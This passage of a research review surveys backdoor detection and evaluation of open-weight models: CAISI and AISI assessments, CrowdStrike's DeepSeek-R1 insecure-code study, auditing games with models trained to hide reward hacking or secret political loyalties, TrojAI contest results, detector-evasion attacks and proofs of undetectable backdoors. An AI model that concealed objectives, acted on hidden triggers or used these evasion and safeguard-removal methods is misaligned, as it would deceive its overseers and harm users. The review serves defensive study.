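The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluates leading Chinese models. Its fullest recent report is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model whose weights Z.ai released in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covered the same model in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the two bodies worked together on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

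| Model | Evaluator | Subjects covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General ability, cyberattacks, agent hijacking, safeguards | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Cyberattacks | Four to seven months behind the best closed models |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Cyberattacks | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models |

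None of the three publications describes a search for hidden behaviour. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it had the access that scanners and weight comparisons need, but it reports only how the model performed on tasks and answered prompts.

The hijacking test is the most relevant to backdoors. CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, then checked whether an agent reading them would carry out an attacker's task. None of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried ever succeeded against GLM-5.2. This is useful evidence about attacks by people who haven't tampered with the model, but a backdoored model could pass the same test if none of the 31 attacks contained its trigger.

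CAISI has also measured one behaviour that depended on a condition, in this case language. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from the developer of Kimi K3, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The testers could find this because they already suspected that the model was censored and that the censorship might vary by language.

The newest evaluations again concern cyberattacks. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September 2026. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In early December, CAISI's GLM-5.3 assessment was still the latest model evaluation on NIST's list of announcements. ABC News' *Staff at the US center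 for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The private company CrowdStrike carried out one of the most detailed public tests of conditional harm in a widely used open-weight model. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examined whether irrelevant political details affect the security of the code DeepSeek-R1 writes.

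The researchers added descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", to 50 programming tasks. They tested 121 combinations of these descriptions and sent every prompt five times, which came to 30,250 requests per model. A second language model rated the security of each program. On a sample of 85 programs that a person had also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

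R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no political details, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, though the two rates give a relative increase of 43%, or about 8 percentage points. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

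The model wrote 250 programs for each combination, so 27.2% means 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. The Tibet example is the most striking one CrowdStrike reports from 121 combinations, and the largest of many differences is usually partly due to chance. The pattern across several political subjects is stronger evidence than that one figure.

Effects of this size are easy to miss. A tester who suspected the word "Tibet" would need about 400 programs with it and 400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, at the usual 5% significance level. A tester who didn't suspect a particular word would have to repeat the test for every candidate. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, since general benchmarks may never include the relevant condition.

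The results do not show that anyone intended the harm. DeepSeek could have planted the behaviour, but it could also be an unintended side effect of other training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, which could then have made its code worse. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike considers this explanation plausible and deliberate training for insecure code unlikely, but acknowledges that it lacks the information to determine the cause.

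VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* overstates the evidence, because "injects" suggests a purpose. Uren (2025), in the legal site Lawfare, said only that the model produces more insecure code when prompts mention these political subjects.

The size of the effect doesn't show whether it was planted, either. Planted backdoors in test models often work nearly every time, whereas R1 avoided serious flaws in almost three-quarters of the Tibet cases. But a careful attacker might prefer a small increase in flaws that looks like ordinary error. An investigator would need DeepSeek's training data and records, or a version of R1 trained without the political material, to tell the explanations apart.

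Some of R1's conditional behaviours may be deliberate and others accidental. It refused 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the task. CrowdStrike tested the raw weights without any external filter, so the model had learned to refuse during training. The developer may well have wanted the model to refuse requests on a banned subject, but the insecure code could be an accident.

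### Auditing for an unknown behaviour

In an audit, unlike a fixed test, the investigator can follow up on clues. For an auditing exercise in 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that grade models' answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

In the auditing game, all three teams with the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts and read replies, failed. Lamerton and Roger (2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*) note in their account of the game that directly questioning the model never worked under realistic conditions.

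Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has the weights but not the training data, and none of the teams worked with that combination. The game therefore shows that more access helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the weights alone. Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate a success rate.

Human audits take days, so researchers have begun to automate them with auditing agents, which are models that plan an investigation, question the model being audited and use analytical tools. Anthropic's first such agent, also from 2025, solved the same game in 13% of its attempts. When the researchers combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%.

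*AuditBench*, which Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2026, gives these agents a broader test. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret loyalties, and the models do not admit to them when asked. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did not help the agent reach the right answer. Agents also found the hidden behaviour much more easily in models trained on documents describing it than in models trained on examples of it. A high score on one set of test models may therefore reflect how their makers planted the behaviour.

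### How much an auditor needs to know

Lamerton and Roger studied secret loyalties, a harder target. Their test models encouraged harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only with a certain kind of user. The researchers then varied what the auditor knew. The table gives the results for five ways of questioning the main test models, with 30 replies per model for each method.

| What the auditor knew | Share of replies that revealed the loyalty |
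|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates the loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0% |
| Whom the loyalty serves, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on model and method |

Knowing who benefits helped more than knowing when the behaviour appears. Even with that knowledge, the best result was 5 out of 30 replies, and several methods found nothing. Petri, an automated auditor that invents scenarios and talks to the model at length, did no better without knowing the beneficiary and could not reliably distinguish the disloyal models from ordinary ones.

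When the researchers gave Petri both the beneficiary and the condition, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model with no planted loyalty gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations. An auditor who sees a suspicious answer therefore has to check whether a comparable clean model gives the same answer, and whether the suspect model favours other politicians equally.

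The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the researchers' own test conversations but less often in most of Petri's, so some audits may have failed because the behaviour rarely occurred in them. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources could make the loyalty more reliable. They tested only methods that rely on prompts and replies, and suggest methods using a model's internals might do better.

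An auditor could in principle test every plausible beneficiary under every plausible condition. With 100 of each and 20 conversations per pair, that would take 200,000 conversations, and the lists might still omit the actual beneficiary or condition. Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors would have to prioritise candidates by asking who has the motive and the means.

### Letting the model talk to itself

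*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer resources and no guessing. The tester gives a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, uses its answer as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times. The text drifts from the opening subject towards the model's fine-tuning data, which may include the trigger. Like Microsoft's scanner, this "self-feeding" relies on the model reproducing what it learned, but it needs no access to the weights.

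The researchers tried 20 opening prompts on each of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion weights. Self-feeding exposed a backdoor in five of the six models, while repeating the same opening prompt succeeded in only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs.

Most individual attempts still failed. Self-feeding worked for 19.2% of the pairs, or 23 out of 120. If every attempt had an independent 19.2% chance, the probability of at least one success in 20 would be

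$$
1-(1-0.192)^{20}\approx 0.986
$$

A method that usually fails on a single attempt can still detect most backdoored models if it is repeated. The chance of success varied between models, however, as 20 attempts on one model revealed nothing. More attempts help only with models that have some tendency to drift towards the trigger.

The test was also easier than a real search in two respects. Each model had backdoors from eleven categories of attack, so self-feeding had many chances to find one, whereas an attacker might plant only one. The backdoors also produced explicit malicious text that software could recognise by keywords, a method that would miss subtler harm.

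Keyword matching caused two false alarms, so 23 of the 25 detections were correct. Hasan and Hossain found that stopping after four steps removed the false alarms, still detected the same five models and used 60% fewer queries. Those figures come from the same six models, so the four-step version needs to be tested on new ones.

### When users can remove the safeguards

A developer cannot monitor or ban someone who runs its model privately. The remaining safeguard is mostly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but AISI writes that users with the weights can often reverse it easily. One technique, abliteration, edits the weights to suppress the model's tendency to refuse.

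Testing the released version therefore gives only a lower limit on the possible misuse. CAISI acknowledges this about GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing an attack step by step. CAISI did not test any version with the refusals removed.

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that the company had added refusal training and systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. The screening and monitoring protect a service that Z.ai runs, but anyone with the weights can run the model without them. After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, as they describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The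 researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and report that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models.

### Testing the worst version before release

A developer can imitate a hostile user before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The team first trained the model to stop refusing. The team then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology, where it could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it had a programming environment. They compared the resulting model with other models.

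The modified model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk in those fields. It was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance what they could do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The result of such a test depends on the skill and resources of the team that runs it. OpenAI had expertise and computing power that few attackers could match in 2025, but the weights remain available as training methods improve, so later attackers may achieve more. The result also covers only the two fields the team chose.

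Worst-case fine-tuning measures how much harm a malicious user could do with a model. It can miss backdoors, which usually target the user. For example, training a model to comply with dangerous requests might never activate a trigger that makes it insert a flaw into somebody's program.

Changes after release can also create hidden behaviour that the original tests could not have detected. In 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues built models that behaved normally as published but became harmful once a user fine-tuned them on harmless data, with the fine-tuning acting as the trigger.

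### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that users cannot train away. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated fine-tuning attacks during training to make it hard for an attacker to recover a dangerous ability. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the attack's settings could defeat this protection. A safeguard can thus look durable because its designers did not try the right attack.

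Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text relevant to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion weights. This filtering did little harm to the models' general ability, and they resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example by a search tool.

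In July 2026, AISI wrote that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. Filtering does little against many backdoors, because the behaviour may require no dangerous knowledge. For example, a model needs only ordinary reading skills to leave a penalty clause out of a contract summary.

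## How have detectors performed in blind tests?

TrojAI, a US intelligence programme, ran the largest set of blind tests. In most rounds, the best detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones well but not perfectly. In the last detection round, which used language models whose malicious answers varied, the best detectors did little better than guessing. The programme also found that detectors often failed on models unlike those they were built for, and that ordinary training can produce flaws that look like backdoors.

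### How the contests worked

IARPA planned TrojAI to last two years and then extended it, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). The main teams came from ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton Labs and SRI International, and outside researchers could also enter. NIST and several other laboratories built the models and ran the tests.

The evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights. Each round covered one type of AI. The evaluators published some of the models with labels so teams could develop their detectors, and kept a test set hidden. Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, and NIST ran them on its own machines with no internet connection, which stopped anyone from examining the test models by hand.

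Teams could submit about every 12 hours and see their scores on a public leaderboard, so they could tune their detectors to the hidden models by trial and error. To check for this, the evaluators kept another hidden group of models, the holdout set, whose scores did not guide the teams.

The early rounds ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which punishes confident mistakes. If a detector gives a model a probability *p* of having a backdoor, the penalty is

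$$
L=-\left[y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\right]
$$

where *y* is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. For a clean model, an answer of 0.5 costs 0.69, 0.9 costs 2.30 and 0.99 costs 4.61. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making them any better at telling models apart. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5.

### Results by type of model

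The table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in selected rounds. Trigger inversion reconstructs an input that activates the backdoor, while weight analysis looks for statistical traces of it in the weights. The trigger inversion column includes a few related methods that also run the model on inputs.

| Round | Type of model | Hidden test models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
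|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 100 | 0.91 | – |
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| March 2021 | Text sentiment classifiers | 504 | 0.95 | – |
| January 2022 | Models for three text tasks | 420 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
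| July 2023 | Agents in a simulated grid | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Android malware classifiers | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic classifiers | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Language models, fixed responses | 12 | 1.00 | – |
| October 2024 | Language models, varied responses | 136 | Below 0.6 (all entries) | Below 0.6 (all entries) |

The network traffic classifiers were also difficult, even though they were small and used designs common in image recognition. Neither approach did much better than 0.7 on them.

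Accuracy also varied widely within rounds. In August 2022, the better detectors correctly classified 67% of models when the backdoor made the model mislabel an object, compared with 89% of the other models. In September 2022, some triggers recoloured the whole picture, like an Instagram filter. Accuracy on backdoored models without such a trigger was more than 20% lower, so a backdoor triggered by a small patch would have been more likely to escape detection than the average suggests.

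The evidence is mixed on whether heavier poisoning of the training data makes backdoors easier to detect. In a second network traffic round, three detectors were right in 48 of 51 cases on models trained on at least 15,000 poisoned examples, but in 13 of 21 cases on models trained on fewer. In the February 2021 image round, heavier poisoning made backdoors harder to find.

### The two language-model rounds

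The April 2024 backdoors each paired a fixed trigger with a fixed response, which made them easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". When given only "mercury", the model tended to complete the phrase because it had appeared so often in the fine-tuning data.

Two detectors, BAIT and one from SRI, achieved a perfect score. BAIT searches for the attacker's output. SRI's detector measured how strongly the beginning of a sequence predicted its end, a sign that the model had memorised the sequence. But the hidden set contained only 12 models. If six had backdoors, finding all six would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 61%. BAIT's result is somewhat stronger because BAIT also scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round at its first attempt, without any tuning.

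The evaluators then made the response less predictable. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the model now answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a related fictional product. The models also produced advertisements that were not in their training data. In the October 2024 round, no detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6. The detectors' cross-entropy was above 1.0, so a program that always gave a probability of 0.5 would have scored better on that measure.

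One possible reason is that BAIT looks for a sentence that the model continues in the same way whatever the prompt, and an advertisement that changes with every question contains no such sentence. But the two rounds also differed in their training data and number of test models, so the results do not establish the cause.

### Why weight analysis weakened

When the researchers kept the data and type of trigger fixed, weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. A small model has little spare capacity, so a backdoor noticeably changes some of its weights. In a large model, many tiny changes can add up to the same behaviour, and each is hard to tell from normal variation.

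Reese and colleagues acknowledge that size was only part of the explanation. A larger model also gives the detector more features to consider, so the detector needs more example models to learn which features matter. The first image round supplied 1,000 training models, but the language-model rounds supplied 12 and 11. With so few examples and billions of weights, many differences between the clean and backdoored models will be coincidental.

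Backdoor detection also got worse when the models were more varied. In August 2022, weight analysis and trigger inversion both scored 0.96 on object-detection models that came in two designs and were all trained on one dataset. In February 2023, when the round used three designs and several datasets, weight analysis fell to 0.75 but trigger inversion fell only to 0.93.

### What trigger inversion costs

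Trigger inversion held up better because it tests what a model does and relies less on resemblance to known examples. It also produces a candidate trigger that an investigator can try, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as models grew larger.

Scanning an object detector for backdoors can be extremely slow. The detector may recognise dozens of objects at many positions in a picture, and the scanner has to consider which object the trigger affects and what the model mistakes it for. In the August 2022 round, existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, but the limit was 10 minutes. Scanning all 144 test models would have taken 300 days on one machine. A team from Purdue University reduced the time to a few hundred seconds per model by dropping unpromising combinations of these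 possibilities early.

Weight analysis was usually much faster than trigger inversion. One team's software processed a round of PDF malware classifiers in about 10 minutes, but needed 34 hours for the February 2023 object detectors. One of the teams suggested using weight analysis as a quick screen and trigger inversion to confirm the suspicious cases.

Trigger inversion improves its guess at the trigger step by step, which works only if the model's output changes gradually as the guess gets closer. TrojAI researchers designed an attack called GRASP that exploits this weakness by altering how the output changes near the trigger. It evaded detectors of this type while the backdoor kept working.

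### Overfitting and poor transfer

A detector overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training models instead of general signs of a backdoor. In the February 2021 image round, three early submissions from one team did very well on the published models and poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next version did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones, which suggests that it overfit less.

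The detectors that the evaluators examined did not perform significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams that built them had not learned the hidden answers through repeated submissions. This makes the leaderboard scores more credible.

Good scores on hidden models did not guarantee good results on models from other rounds. The evaluators ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. One team's December 2020 detector did well in its own round but poorly on the August 2020 and February 2021 models, although all three rounds involved image classifiers. Another team's detectors transferred better with each round. NIST warns on its *Results* page that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

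Moving to a different type of AI usually meant redesigning the detector. An agent's backdoor, for example, may affect a sequence of actions instead of a single answer. One method examined how a model's weights would need to change in response to suspicious inputs. It scored 0.90 on image classifiers but 0.51 on the object detectors of February 2023, about the same as guessing. Transfer was easier between similar settings. A detector for agents in one simulated world scored 0.99 there and 0.98 in a related world without adjustment.

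### Backdoors that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, partly because scanners can find "natural" trojans in clean models. These are real faults that nobody planted, such as the shortcut from grass to cows described earlier.

How often a patch fools a model is not enough to distinguish a backdoor from a natural weakness. In the object-detection rounds, patches that exploited natural weaknesses could fool a clean model more than 50% of the time. The triggers that the Purdue team reconstructed from backdoored models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, because these models responded fully only to the exact pattern.

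A tool called Ex-Ray tries to tell planted backdoors apart from accidental ones. If a scanner finds a patch that makes a classifier mistake cats for dogs, Ex-Ray identifies the internal features that distinguish ordinary cats from ordinary dogs, then checks whether the patch acts on the same features. If it does, the patch probably exploits a natural difference, such as the shape of the ears. Ex-Ray improved one existing scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41%. But attackers can also choose a natural feature as their trigger, such as a red car in the picture, and Ex-Ray might then dismiss a planted backdoor as an accident.

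A positive result therefore means that some input reliably makes the model misbehave. That may be enough reason not to use the model, but accusing its developer of sabotage would require other evidence, such as training records. Results for language models can be ambiguous in a similar way. For example, the phrase about becoming a doctor in biology that nearly triggered Microsoft's scanner came from a clean model.

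Detectors may raise more false alarms on the ordinary models people download than they did on the contest models. The evaluators tried to make their models accurate and resistant to misleading inputs, so that detectors would not mistake poor training for a backdoor. Models in the August 2020 round lacked this protection, and natural triggers were common in them. Ordinary models may lack it too.

### The academic challenge

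An academic competition in 2022 produced more encouraging results, though only on image classifiers. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*) made the backdoors harder to detect by starting from clean models and keeping the altered weights and behaviour close to the originals. The best of three established detectors scored 0.74 on these models, while the winning entry, a simple classifier trained on summary statistics from each layer's weights, scored 0.9998.

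The organisers then invited entrants to design backdoors that evade detection. Three established detectors scored at most 0.60 on models backdoored with one of the best evasion methods, but the entrants built new detectors that scored 1.00. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that evades existing detectors may not evade a new one.

That conclusion depends on the examples the defender can learn from. In the main detection contest, entrants received 1,000 labelled models made in the same way as the hidden ones. Someone checking a downloaded model rarely has examples of the attacker's method. Even the winners struggled to locate the trigger. The best entry's predicted patches had an average overlap score of only 28% with the real ones, where 100% is a perfect match.

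TrojAI researchers later used the competition's models to study a weakness of weight analysis. Rearranging a network's internal units can leave its behaviour unchanged but reorders its weights. On traffic-sign classifiers trained from random starting values, a simple weight-based detector scored 0.44. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the score to 0.90. On similar models that started from the same pre-trained weights, where the order already matched, sorting reduced the score from 0.98 to 0.81 because it discarded useful information about position.

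### What an alarm is worth

The value of an alarm depends on how often a detector flags clean models, and small tests reveal little about that. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. To find the highest false positive rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence, one can ask which rate *f* would produce no false alarms 5% of the time:

$$
(1-f)^{13}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.21
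$$

The true false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as about 21%. Showing that it is below 1% would require testing 299 clean models with no false alarms.

Even a false positive rate of 1% can produce far more false alarms than real detections when backdoors are rare. The Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 88%. Suppose a detector with that success rate and a 1% false positive rate scans 100,000 models, of which 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor. It would correctly flag about 88 models and wrongly flag about 999.

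| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 999 | 1,087 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 98,901 | 98,913 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The share of real models with backdoors is unknown, but if it is 1 in 1,000, only 88 of the 1,087 alarms are correct, or about 8%. If the false positive rate were 21%, about 0.4% of alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the rate would have to be below 0.09%, and confirming that would take tests on about 3,400 clean models with no false alarms.

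The detector is still useful in this example, because a model it does not flag has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of containing a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan. This assumes that real attackers use backdoors as easy to find as those in the test.

Running a second, fully independent detector of the same quality on the flagged models would leave about 77 backdoored models and 10 clean ones flagged, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Real detectors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a natural trojan that causes a false alarm in one may also cause one in the other.

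A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still perform poorly at such a low false positive rate. Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.92, typical of TrojAI's better results on images and text, would catch only about 37% of backdoored models if it flagged 1% of clean ones.

### Are traditional methods obsolete?

In February 2024, before the two language-model rounds, programme manager Kristopher Reese told IARPA that the teams were "making great strides in proving that this is not an unsolvable problem". Two years later, Reese and colleagues judged that language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible, because there are so many possible inputs and because new triggers, such as abstract ideas or the context of a conversation, are subtle.

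The number of possible inputs is a strong argument against older forms of trigger inversion, which did poorly when Shen and colleagues adapted them to language models. It is a weaker argument against BAIT and Microsoft's scanner, which do not search every input. Both found most of the fixed-output backdoors in their designers' tests, and BAIT scanned even large models in under two hours on average. Detecting such backdoors is therefore feasible, so it is too broad to call detection "obsolete".

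The point about subtlety is better supported. The October 2024 backdoors had fixed triggers, yet no detector did much better than guessing, perhaps partly because the backdoors produced varied responses. Insecure-code backdoors also produce varied output, and Microsoft's scanner later found most of them in its tests, but it used a check designed for that harm. A trigger defined by its meaning would make the search even harder.

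The newer results also come mostly from models that the scanners' designers poisoned themselves. BAIT got perfect scores in a blind test in April 2024, but that test covered very few models and the easiest type of backdoor. The 136 hidden models from October 2024 would be a harder test for the newer scanners, particularly if designers had to submit their scanners without knowing that the backdoors produced advertisements.

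## Can any method prove a model clean, or make it clean?

No known method can prove that an ordinary language model has no backdoor. Cryptographers have shown that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, although their strongest result covers only very simple networks. Several methods can weaken a backdoor even when its trigger is unknown, and in some 2026 tests they cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to below 10%. But other backdoors survive these methods, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether they worked.

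### Undetectable backdoors

A better detector might have caught the backdoors that TrojAI's detectors missed. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could build a backdoor that no practical detector would catch. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, for example by changing the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

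Let *h* be a model from honest training and *h̃* a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector *A* flags the two at almost the same rate:

$$
\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right|\le \text{a negligible amount}
$$

"Efficient" means the detector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such a detector does no better than guessing against an undetectable backdoor. A detector with unlimited time might still succeed, so the proofs depend on assumptions about which problems computers cannot solve quickly.

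The result depends on what the tester can see.

| | Tester can only send inputs | Tester also has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| What the attacker changes | Adds a hidden check to the model | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden patterns in noisy data, are hard |
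| What the tester cannot do | Find any input on which the clean and backdoored models differ | Tell a backdoored model from a clean one |

The proof that a tester without the weights cannot detect the backdoor relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature and changes its answer only if it is. A tester who found an input that activated the backdoor would have forged a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Having the weights would not help the tester find such an input, so trigger inversion would fail too. But a tester with the weights might notice that the model contains a signature check.

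Hiding the backdoor from someone who has the weights is harder. The proof covers a training method that fills the network's first layer with random numbers and trains only the last layer. The attacker replaces those numbers with others that look random but contain a secret pattern, then uses the pattern to flip the model's answers. Anyone who could distinguish the two sets of numbers could also solve a lattice problem of the kind that underlies quantum-resistant encryption.

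This weakens one of the safeguards described earlier, a proof that the developer ran the stated training program on the stated data. The attacker in this example does that and tampers only with the random numbers, so the proof would also have to cover where those numbers came from.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can build certain undetectable backdoors in classifiers, so no detector can catch every possible one. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad, because a detector could still catch all the backdoors that real attackers plant if those attackers use cruder methods such as data poisoning. Their 2022 paper suggests that poisoning the data would probably leave detectable traces.

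### When a defender can win

A defender has a better chance when examining one input at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function *f*, which answers 0 or 1, and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. Chance selects a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
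3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that gives a different answer from *f* on the trigger but differs from *f* on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The main theorem gives the best success rate that a defender with unlimited computing time can guarantee:

$$
\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)
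$$

Here Θ means "equal up to constant factors", and *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the allowed functions are. It is the largest number of inputs to which those functions can assign every possible combination of 0s and 1s. For example, functions that output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1, because they can assign either value to any single number but cannot assign 1 to a smaller number and 0 to a larger one.

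The defender therefore does better when the backdoor affects fewer inputs. Rare triggers are the hardest to find by testing, but this defender already has the suspicious input and only has to judge whether the function's output on it is odd. If the allowed functions are simple, one that changes its output on very few inputs has to be unusual.

The proof turns this into a procedure. Suppose *d* is 10 and the backdoor affects 1 input in 10,000. The defender collects the function's answers to 2,000 random inputs. The chance that the backdoor affects any of them is only 18%. The defender learns a new function from those answers and uses it to predict the answer to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the result differs from the original function's answer. In this example, the defender is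 right at least about 98.5% of the time.

The general procedure is too slow to be practical, and some kinds of function have no fast alternative. Christiano and colleagues proved this for the class of reasonably small circuits, which can carry out any short computation. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent versions it came from. Under these assumptions, an attacker can hide the trigger as a special case inside a scrambled circuit, and no fast defender does noticeably better than chance.

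Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a one in a million chance of needing 30 or more questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually requires such a long path, so the defender can detect it by counting the questions. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function reached its answer. They hope for similar defences for neural networks but have few examples so far.

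### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses handwashing, which removes germs you cannot see, to explain how someone might remove a backdoor without detecting it.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gets 15% of questions wrong, including 20 + 30, which an attacker has sabotaged. The user can find the answer without asking that question by picking a random number, such as 57, and asking for 20 + 57 and 30 − 57. The program answers 77 and 73, then adds those to get 50. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time if the errors are independent, and a majority vote over 101 attempts with different random numbers is right about 99% of the time.

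The 2024 paper extends this idea to models whose correct answers follow a simple rule. If the rule is close to linear, the defender can query the model at two random points on a line through the suspicious input and extrapolate from the results to estimate the correct answer. Taking the median of repeated estimates removes the influence of occasional bad points. The number of queries does not depend on how many features the input has, whereas training a new linear model takes at least roughly as many examples as there are features. The method loses precision, however, and with 100 features the guarantee for the basic version allows an error 2,000 times larger than the model's error on ordinary inputs.

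Other versions work for polynomial rules and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. All of them need only query access to the model, so they work even against backdoors that nobody can detect. Their main assumption is that the correct answers to the task follow a rule of the right kind.

### From theorems to language models

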